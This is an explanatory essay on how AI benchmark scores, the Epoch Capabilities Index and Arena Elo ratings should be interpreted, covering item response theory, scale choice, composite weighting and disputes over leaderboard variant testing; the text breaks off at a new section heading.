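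The right measure depends on the purpose. Percentage points are appropriate when every extra item solved is worth the same. The ratio of error rates is more useful when a person has to repair each failure by hand, because halving the error rate halves that person's work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives two extreme cases. For an autopilot, perhaps only the last fraction of a percent matters, because anything less reliable is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, perhaps any success rate above zero would be transformative. For example, if a system finds a proof in 1% of independent attempts, 100 attempts will produce at least one proof about 63% of the time, and a proof checker can identify it.

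Log-odds treat successes and failures symmetrically. Comparing two scores by their log-odds gives nearly the same result as taking the ratio of their error rates when both are near the ceiling, and the ratio of their accuracies when both are near the floor. In each of the three tests at the start of this section, every step in ability added exactly 1 to the log-odds, but only because all the items within a test were equally difficult.

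Suppose that half the items have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2. Models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 will score 50, 61, 74 and 86%. These abilities are equally spaced, but the log-odds of the total score rise by 0.45, 0.60 and 0.78. Someone who used the log-odds to measure ability would think it was accelerating, when the growing steps come only from the mixture of items. Correcting for the mixture requires the results on individual items and a fitted model of ability.

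### Averaging across benchmarks

Many composite scores average the percentages from several benchmarks. If the weights are equal, a point on one benchmark counts as much as a point on any other, so a gain of five points on grade-school arithmetic offsets a loss of five on research mathematics. Splitting a coding benchmark in two also doubles the weight of coding. The benchmarks on which models differ most have the most influence on the ranking, even if they are not the most important.

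Here are two imaginary models with different strengths.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Equal weights | 60% mathematics | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 72.5 | 77.0 | 1.47 |
| Model B | 76% | 70% | 73.0 | 73.6 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, B leads by half a point. A takes the lead once mathematics counts for more than about 51% of the total. A also leads if we average log-odds with equal weights instead of percentages, because log-odds rise faster as a score approaches 100%. If one model had won on both benchmarks, it would have led under any positive weights, and under any rescaling of each benchmark that kept its scores in the same order.

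Published composites also rank models differently. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index for software engineering. The index is not a plain average, but its makers still have to choose which benchmarks to include. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead on the company's Intelligence Index. The two models are good at different things and the two indices weight those things differently, so the disagreement doesn't show that either index is wrong.

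Vaintrob doubts that the distortions would cancel out even in a large collection of benchmarks, because the same fashions and incentives influence which benchmarks people build. She suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may amount to something like three independent pieces of evidence. Her warning about trends seems right to me, though it doesn't establish how much the benchmarks overlap in practice.

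### From the score to what people care about

Lewis agrees that a score, taken purely as a score, is on a ratio scale, so scores of 10, 11, 13 and 20% do accelerate. But people seldom care about the score itself. To reach a conclusion about what they do care about, they have to infer from the score to what the test measured, and then from that to what matters to them. A mathematics test, for example, measures how well someone answers mathematics questions, which is related to being good at mathematics but not the same.

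An ordering can carry over through both steps even if the connections are loose. If Lewis gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and a friend gets 4, he is probably the better mathematician, though how probable depends on how reliable and relevant the test is. But it would be absurd to conclude that he is 50% better. Converting the scores to odds (3 to 2 and 2 to 3) doesn't help, since it only changes the ratio from 1.5 to 2.25. Lewis argues that the connections have to be almost as strict as laws for the size of a difference to carry over.

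His examples from sport show that the two steps can fail separately. We can say that someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time is nearly the same thing as what we mean by speed. Running speed is also part of being good at football, and a stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as well. But a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football, so the step from speed to football ability fails.

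Lewis may ask too much by requiring near-identity before anyone uses the size of a gap. If a model gains 40 points in the middle of a varied benchmark and its successor gains one point, the first gain in ability was probably larger, even if nobody can say how many times larger. His argument is much stronger against the usual comparisons, which are between gains of similar size at different points on the scale.

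A commenter on Vaintrob's essay defends percent correct by arguing that we use it for people, and that exams are at least passable at sorting them into jobs. But this sorting requires little more than an ordering, and Lewis points out that we usually turn exam results into ranks or pass marks before using them.

A better defence is that some scores are meaningful without a theory of ability. Suppose a company receives 10,000 support requests a year and tests a model on a random sample of 400. If the model resolves 60% of the sample, it would resolve about 6,000 requests in a year, with a standard error of about 245. An improvement from 60% to 70% means 1,000 more resolved requests, and so does an improvement from 80% to 90%. Equal gains in percent correct are therefore equal gains in requests resolved, and a model that scores 80% resolves twice as many requests as one that scores 40%.

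This works because the items are a random sample from a defined body of work, and the company cares about how much of that work the model can do. Few benchmarks are built like this. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* recommends that designers define precisely what they are measuring and choose items that cover its full scope. Vaintrob makes a cautious exception for GDPval, which she understands as an attempt to sample knowledge work representatively and compare AI output with human output in blind pairs. GDPval's score is still a win rate against people, which is not the share of the work that AI can do, since an answer can lose the comparison and still be good enough to use.

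If some requests matter more than others, the company may prefer to weight them by the staff hours they take, and equal gains in the share of requests resolved need not be equal gains in the share of hours. The company's percentage also depends on one year's requests, and the mix will change. If the model takes over every request it can resolve, and the company draws next year's test only from the requests its staff still handle, the same model will score close to zero.

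## Can a statistical model of ability turn test scores into an interval scale?

It can, but only with an assumption about how ability turns into right answers, and test results seldom show which assumption is correct. The examples in the previous section pretended that we already knew the models' abilities. Item response theory (IRT) estimates them from the answers. Its simplest version, the **Rasch model**, is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and uses the same logistic curve as those examples, in which the log-odds of success equal θ − b. The **two-parameter model** gives each item a slope, a, as well as a difficulty, b:

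$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The slope measures how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In the Rasch model every slope is 1, so one more unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72. In the two-parameter model the effect differs from item to item, and items can even swap places. Suppose one item has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and another has a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 3. An AI model of ability 0 solves the first 50% of the time and the second 18% of the time. An AI model of ability 1 solves them 73% and 82% of the time, so it finds the second item easier. (A three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing.)

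The **link function** is the curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. Most of the dispute is about where this function comes from.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The statistician starts out knowing neither the abilities nor the difficulties, and usually estimates them by finding the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The probability of that pattern, for given values, is called the likelihood.

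In a fitted Rasch model, each AI model's predicted chances of success add up to the number of items it solved, and each item's predicted chances add up to the number of AI models that solved it. If an AI model solved 12 of 20 items and the current estimates of ability and difficulty predict 10.5, its ability estimate is too low. If nine AI models solved an item and the estimates predict 11, the item's difficulty estimate is too low. Correcting one estimate changes other predicted totals, so a computer repeats the corrections until all the totals match. An AI model that solved all 20 items gets no finite ability estimate, because its predicted total approaches 20 as the estimate rises but never reaches it.

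This method can compare AI models that took different tests. Suppose the items within each test are equally difficult, and model A solves 50% of an old test and 27% of a new one. The new test must be one unit harder than the old one. If model B solves 50% of the new test, it is one unit more able than A, and we would expect it to solve 73% of the old test, which it never took.

The answers don't fully determine the model's parameters. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap θ − b unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. In the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions the same. The ability estimates can therefore change by θ′ = kθ + c, with k positive, and these are exactly the admissible transformations of an interval scale. (In the Rasch model the slopes are fixed at 1, so only the zero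 is free and the result is a difference scale.) This match does not by itself show that IRT has turned a count of right answers into an interval scale of ability.

### Lord's objection

The conclusion holds only if the link function is fixed. Frederic Lord, who wrote the story about the football numbers, made this point in 1975. If we replace every ability θ with f(θ) and every difficulty b with f(b), where f is any increasing function, we can rewrite the link function so that every predicted probability stays the same. Both versions then fit any set of answers equally well.

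For example, let f be the exponential function. The Rasch formula becomes

$$p=\frac{\theta'}{\theta'+b'},\qquad \theta'=e^{\theta},\quad b'=e^{b}$$

| | Ability θ | Ability θ′ | Chance on an item with b = 1 (b′ = 2.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |
| Model B | 1 | 2.72 | 50% |
| Model C | 2 | 7.39 | 73% |

C's lead over B equals B's lead over A in the θ column, but is 2.7 times B's lead over A in the θ′ column. The last column is the same on both scales.

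Followers of Rasch reply that the additive form of his model is a claim about the world, which data can refute. Perline, Wright and Wainer argued this in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979). Conjoint measurement theory shows when two factors, here ability and difficulty, combine by addition. It uses only the order of the success rates in a table of people and items. One condition is that if one item is harder than another for some people, it is harder for everyone. The pair of items in the two-parameter example above fails this condition. If a rich enough table meets all the conditions, the abilities and difficulties that add up to produce its order are unique except for their zero and unit, whatever the link function. Perline and colleagues analysed two data sets with both Rasch's methods and conjoint measurement.

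This is a good reply to the charge that the intervals are pure invention, since many tables would fail. It leaves two problems. First, any table that fits a difference, θ − b, also fits a ratio, θ′/b′, as in the example above, so the preference for addition is a convention. The same is true in physics, where we could replace every length with its exponential and multiply instead of adding. But lengths measured in the usual way also appear in many other simple laws, and nobody has found such laws for test-taking ability.

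The other problem is that real tables are small and noisy, so several link functions usually fit. The main alternative to the logistic curve is the cumulative normal curve. With suitable units the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, but they space scores near 0% and 100% differently. The step from 99% to 99.9% is half as long as the step from 50% to 99% on the logistic curve, and a third as long on the normal curve. Enough data can sometimes show which curve fits better. As Lewis recounts in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. He thinks that results near 0% and 100% on AI benchmarks are too noisy for a similar test.

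Lewis also reports an oddity noticed by the psychologist Joel Michell. If every test-taker solved all the items below their ability and none above it, the answers would give only an order, because nothing would show how far apart the items were. The intervals come entirely from inconsistent performance, so a test with perfectly sharp items would produce a weaker scale. Lewis suggests resolving this by treating an item with a gradual curve as carrying more information than one with a sharp threshold. This works only if the inconsistency reflects ability rather than, say, a fault in how the test was run.

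### A finding that depended on the scale

Schoolchildren's reading scores show how much the choice of scale can matter. The economists Fryer and Levitt found that the gap in scores between Black and white American children is modest when they enter kindergarten and widens sharply in the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether the gap would still widen if the scores were put on a different scale.

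They begin with an imaginary test of three skills that children always learn in the same order. A child with none of the skills gets an a, and a child with all three gets a d. Two Black children get a and c, and two white children get b and c. A year later, each child has learned one more skill. The table gives the difference between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

| Assumed spacing of the grades | Gap at first | Gap a year later |
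|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| b and c almost equal | 1.15 | 0 |
| a and b almost equal, and c and d almost equal | 0 | 1.15 |

The gap can stay the same, vanish or appear where there was none, and all three versions keep the grades in the right order. Equal steps may not suit the skills behind the grades, even though they look natural. Bond and Lang point out that the skills could be reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, or literacy in English, literacy in Latin and fluent conversation in Latin. Few people would space those two sets of skills in the same way.

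Bond and Lang then used two American surveys. On the original scale of the reading test in the first, the gap grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. In the second, which provided data on 11,414 children, it grew from 0.4 to about 0.75. They searched by computer for order-preserving transformations of the scores that made this growth as large or as small as possible. They concluded that the order of the scores shows only that the gap grew by between 0 and 0.6 standard deviations. They thought that all the growth up to first grade, and a fair share of the later growth, probably came from the choice of scale.

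The scores in the second survey already came from an IRT model, but this had not solved the problem. Bond and Lang report that some experts in educational measurement found their paper "deeply disturbing" and others thought it could not be important, but none who replied claimed that test scores are on an interval scale. The size of the gap at one time depended less on the choice of scale than its growth did. In an earlier draft, Bond and Lang estimated the third-grade gap at half a standard deviation or more on every scale they used.

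One remedy is to tie the scores to an outcome people care about. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant from year to year. The spacing between scores then reflects differences in education rather than reading, and education may be what a policymaker wanted to know about. Penney (2017) instead proposes a way to normalise scores that gives the same result under any order-preserving transformation, and argues that it has equal intervals under fairly weak assumptions. The equal intervals depend on those assumptions, because order alone can't establish them. Bond and Lang had already made this point about percentile ranks, which are also unchanged by any such transformation,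 but using them means treating every step in rank as equally valuable.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks, treating each one as a single item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version. The score of AI model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

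where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They used whole-benchmark scores because developers often don't publish results on individual questions. They acknowledge that, as with a plain average, splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight.

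Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

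A gain of 5 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. The index therefore lacks the Rasch model's most attractive property, which is that one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so someone has to choose them. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch now fits the equation with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each number, and then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale in the same way, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its two reference values may change.

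The original estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. If we rescale them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, GPT-4 is at 125. (Epoch's later fit, with more data, puts it at 126.) On both scales, the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5's figure is 1.46 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the original scale and 1.15 times on the new one, so it is meaningless to say that one AI model's ECI is some percentage higher than another's.

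### The assumption behind the equal intervals

Ho and colleagues say that their intervals come from an assumption that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except when the benchmark is much too easy or much too hard. They use the logistic curve to smooth the corners where the line levels off. They also tried a **clipped linear** link, which is a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit.

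Two curves that fit equally well can still give different gaps between AI models. Suppose three models have the following scores, and nobody ran model C on the old benchmark.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

With the logistic curve, C's lead over B equals B's lead over A. With the clipped linear curve, C's lead over B is about one and a half times B's lead over A, because scores on the new benchmark rise by 15 points from A to B and by 23 from B to C. If the models came out a year apart, progress would look steady with the logistic curve and would seem to speed up with the clipped linear one. Both curves fit all five scores perfectly. Their predictions differ only for the missing score, C's on the old benchmark, which would be 88% with the logistic curve and 100% with the clipped linear curve.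 About four fifths of the scores in the original ECI table were missing, and people have little reason to test new AI models on benchmarks that look saturated.

The FAQ calls the ECI scale linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is a stronger claim than a good fit can support. The FAQ also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

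In a fit that included older AI models, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump (0.99) was much larger than the first (0.61), although many people had found the first more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the stream of notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less striking, or that the estimates for the older models are unreliable because data on them are sparse.

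Lewis explains the intervals more simply, as products of the modelling assumptions that may not match anyone's impressions. Lord's argument shows how easily they can change. If we replace every capability and difficulty x with 1 − e^(−x), and adjust the link function to match, WinoGrande stays at 0 and all the predicted scores stay the same. But the three models are now at 0.64, 0.80 and 0.93, so the first jump is the larger one. Neither scale fits the benchmark scores better, so the fit can't show that people's impressions were wrong.

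### Lewis's two objections

The first objection is that the intervals depend on the link function. Lewis considers this relatively minor, because a different curve would change the gaps between particular AI models but leave the overall picture much the same. As a check, he discarded the intervals by replacing each model's ECI with its rank. The ranks and the original scores had a correlation of about 0.97.

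That figure is less informative than it sounds. For a large sample from a normal distribution, the correlation between the values and their ranks is √(3/π), or about 0.98, so almost any well-behaved set of scores would produce a high correlation. Lewis makes a similar point. A high correlation across some 200 AI models can also coexist with large errors in the gaps between a few of them, often the newest models, which people most want to compare. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. This range assumes that the logistic curve is correct, so it leaves out any uncertainty about the curve itself.

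Lewis's second objection, which he considers more serious, is that the ECI depends on the benchmarks in much the same way that ranks depend on how often companies release AI models. Ranks would make a terrible measure of progress, he argues, because a company with a greatly improved model could release it at once and move the top rank up by one, or release ninety-nine intermediate versions first and move it up by a hundred. Similarly, people design benchmarks to separate current AI models from each other and from the next few. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to smaller and smaller differences, the scores might rise as steadily as before.

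In principle, the slopes correct for this. A benchmark that separates AI models more sharply gets a steeper slope, so the equation converts a given rise in its score into a smaller gain in capability. But the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from position and steepness. Whether the benchmark tests coding or guessing where photographs were taken, a rise from 27% to 50% would have to represent the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis doubts this. **Mokken scaling** assumes only that scores rise with capability, so it orders the AI models but provides no intervals.

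He did find that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, or about twice as steep when he removed a part of the fitting procedure that pulls the slopes towards zero. He thinks this may help to explain an apparent speed-up in the index in 2024, but he also offers innocent explanations. The benchmarks may really have become sharper, and the equation may have corrected for it properly. Or the very easy and very hard benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most AI models score near the ceiling or the floor on them. His evidence shows that the slopes have to correct for large differences between benchmarks, but it doesn't show that they do so badly.

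Ho and colleagues had tested a related worry, that companies train their AI models to do well on particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading companies publish scores than on others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best AI models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. This is some reassurance about companies training for benchmarks, but Lewis's concern is that designers aim benchmarks at AI models, which could affect both groups of benchmarks.

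A single number also has to cover skills that don't always improve together. In the same paper, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on the photograph game. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a refit by outsiders, replaces the single capability with four, including scientific knowledge and the ability to act as an agent. Lewis adds that if the hardest new benchmarks mostly test coding, a model that is especially good at coding will rise on the index partly because the meaning of "capability" has shifted towards coding.

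Lewis's essay and the *Rosetta Stone* paper agree on more than the word "linear" suggests. Ho and colleagues write in the paper that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and that capability can't really be reduced to one number. Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain, a lead author on the paper, commented on a draft of Lewis's essay, though Lewis says that such help does not imply agreement.

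Lewis doubts that better benchmarks would remove the difficulty. Even if designers built a set of benchmarks with equal slopes, so that the Rasch model fitted, the index would be a sound scale only of how well AI models answer benchmark questions, which, as with his mathematics test, is not the same as how able they are.

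## What does a difference in Elo rating between two language models mean?

It gives the odds that people will prefer one model's answer to the other's. The best-known ratings of this kind come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote. In the underlying Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats B are the ratio of their strengths, v(A) / v(B). The Elo rating R is a logarithm of v plus an arbitrary constant c:

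$$R=400\log_{10}v+c,\qquad P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 26 | 1.16 to 1 | 54% |
| 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction. It does change the ratio between ratings of 1,500 and 1,000, which falls from 1.5 to 1.25 when they become 2,500 and 2,000. The ratio between two models' strengths stays the same, because a 500-point lead means that one strength is about 18 times the other, whatever constant is added to the ratings.

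The strengths also have a true zero, since a competitor with a strength of 0 would lose to everyone, as Lewis explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis learned this from the philosopher Toby Ord. Doubling a competitor's strength doubles its odds against every opponent but not its chance of winning, which rises from 50% to 67% against an equal opponent and from 90% to 95% against a weak one.

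The constant does vary in practice. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, gave GPT-4 Turbo a rating of 1,217 in December 2023. An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which publishes the code behind the leaderboard, ranks the much newer Gemini 2.5 Pro first with a rating of only 1,124. These ratings come from separate fits with different zeros, so they can't be meaningfully compared. Arena's (2026) leaderboard of 22 November includes both models, and ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th and the 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo 284th.

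### Odds that multiply along a chain

The ratings also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then the predicted odds of A beating C are 6 to 1, because v(A)/v(C) is the product of v(A)/v(B) and v(B)/v(C). The corresponding rating leads, 120 and 191 points, add up to 311.

This is a strong assumption. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena, describe it as transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But the Bradley-Terry model requires more than transitivity. If A beat C with odds of only 3 to 1, the results would still be transitive, but no set of strengths would fit all three.

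Elo ratings cannot represent cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that language model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair gets the same number of votes, all three models win half their contests, so they get equal ratings, which predict a 50% win rate for every pair. If A and C never meet, the fitted ratings put A 294 points above C and predict that A would win 84% of their contests, when it would actually win 30%.

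Adding competitors can also change the order of two models. Suppose nine copies of C join the original three models, and every pair again gets the same number of votes. B does well against all the Cs and A does badly, so the fit now puts B 218 points above A, even though A still beats B 70% of the time.

The Elo difference between two models depends on how ties are counted. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, as chess does. If model A wins 60 votes against model B and loses 40, it leads by 70 Elo points. If another 100 voters call it a tie, A's score is 110 out of 200, or 55%, and its lead falls to 35. Someone who discarded the ties would still report 70. When ties are included, a rating difference predicts an average score rather than a share of wins.

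The odds multiply only on the logistic curve. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The logistic curve predicts that A will lose to C once in 82 contests, but the cumulative normal curve, which chess ratings once used, predicts one loss in about 193. The choice of curve hardly matters for models with similar ratings. If both win rates are 60%, the two curves predict that A will beat C 69.2% and 69.4% of the time.

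### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two models, chosen by the site, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask only which answer is better because a consistent grading standard is hard to set for so many people. By January 2024, they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

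At first, Arena updated its ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. Under this method, a rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and predicted results. With a K of 20, a player with a predicted score of 0.25 gains 15 points for a win and drops 5 for a loss. Recent games therefore count for more than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline. But most language models on the site don't change, and Arena has a record of every vote, so in December 2023 LMSYS switched to finding the ratings that make all the recorded votes, taken together, most probable.

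Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would pick that pair of models. Otherwise the pairs compared most often would have the most influence. This corrects for uneven voting between pairs, but it doesn't help with the nine copies of C, where every pair already had equal weight.

The new method assumes that each model stays the same, so LMSYS began rating different versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version got 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS wasn't sure whether people preferred the older version, the voters or their prompts had changed, or the older version had benefited from being removed before the newest models arrived. When LMSYS put it back on the site, it stayed ahead over its first 1,000 new votes. On the November 2026 leaderboard it still ranks higher, at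 307th against the June version's 318th.

That leaderboard draws on 9.2 million votes and covers 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A lead of 7 points predicts a win rate of 51%, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report in Chinese, notes that this lead is within the margin of error. Arena now reports each model's rank along with the best and worst ranks that the uncertainty allows. The tenth model has 1,501, so the leader would beat it only about 54% of the time. Further down, Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model, has 1,305, which gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected score of 78% against it.

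### What moves the gaps

Elo ratings depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If half the prompts are about coding, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. If only a fifth of them are about coding, A wins 46% and trails by 28 points. When Arena counts only prompts about software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rating of 1,549 and its lead shrinks from 7 points to 1.

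Some prompts also separate models more sharply than others. Arena has a separate leaderboard for the 5.5% of prompts it considers expert-level, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports wider separations between models on these. Games differ in the same way. Lewis points out that the stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football, and that luck matters more in backgammon than in chess. A 100-point lead always means the same odds, but those odds can require a much larger difference in skill in one game than in another.

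The mixture changes whenever Arena changes how it collects votes. In May 2026, it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests between two models. These chats had longer, harder prompts and involved more coding. Arena found that their voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so it corrected for both biases when fitting the ratings. The absence of ties among these votes should by itself slightly widen the gaps between ratings.

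Voters' standards can change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, a rough proxy for the same person. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is good evidence that people's comparisons are steadier than their absolute judgments.

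A rise in "both are bad" votes can shrink the rating gap between two models even if neither model changes. In 14 pairs that Chen and colleagues could follow through both years, these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the stronger model always won 60% of the decisive votes, there were no ordinary ties, and the fit treated "both are bad" as a tie, that rise would reduce its lead from 59 points to 54.

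Finally, people may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024) tried to separate the effect of style from that of content by including four features when fitting the ratings: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. If A leads B by 70 points, and A's extra length accounts for an estimated 50 of them based on all the votes, the adjusted lead is 20. Arena reported that with these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

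The adjusted gap is better if people mistake length for quality, because the control removes that bias. But if longer answers contain more of what people asked for, the control removes part of what made the model better. In August 2025, Arena returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

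Companies can also influence the ratings by choosing which models to publish. Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Arena and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of several will on average be too high, even if the variants are identical.

How much this matters is disputed. The paper's summary of its simulation says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but its main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that the simulation drew the variants' ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the effect fades as new votes arrive.

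Arena's figure is plausible for identical models. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would on average be rated about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice. It got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked in between. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. They do, so the ranks of those four models meant little too. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, though those margins also overlap.

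Arena's defence is weaker when the variants really differ. A company that picks the variant Arena's voters like best will keep its advantage however many new votes arrive. Arena thinks this is good, because a benchmark should help companies find their best models. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for anything else. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came ninth in LMArena's example fit, between Grok 3 Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026 those two models ranked 158th and 161st, while the version of Maverick that Meta released ranked 260th. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Meta had not tuned the released version for the leaderboard.

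In their audit, Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena's data was distributed. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, although it listed only 47 as retired. Ratings can then depend on long chains of indirect comparisons.

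To measure the effect of training on Arena data, they trained models on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This equals a gain of about 200 Elo points against the same opponent, but the training did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on Arena itself could be quite different.

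Arena also denied any favouritism, saying that every developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena has since become a business, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts its annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested before release as "preliminary" until they collect enough new votes.

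### From "preferred" to "more capable"

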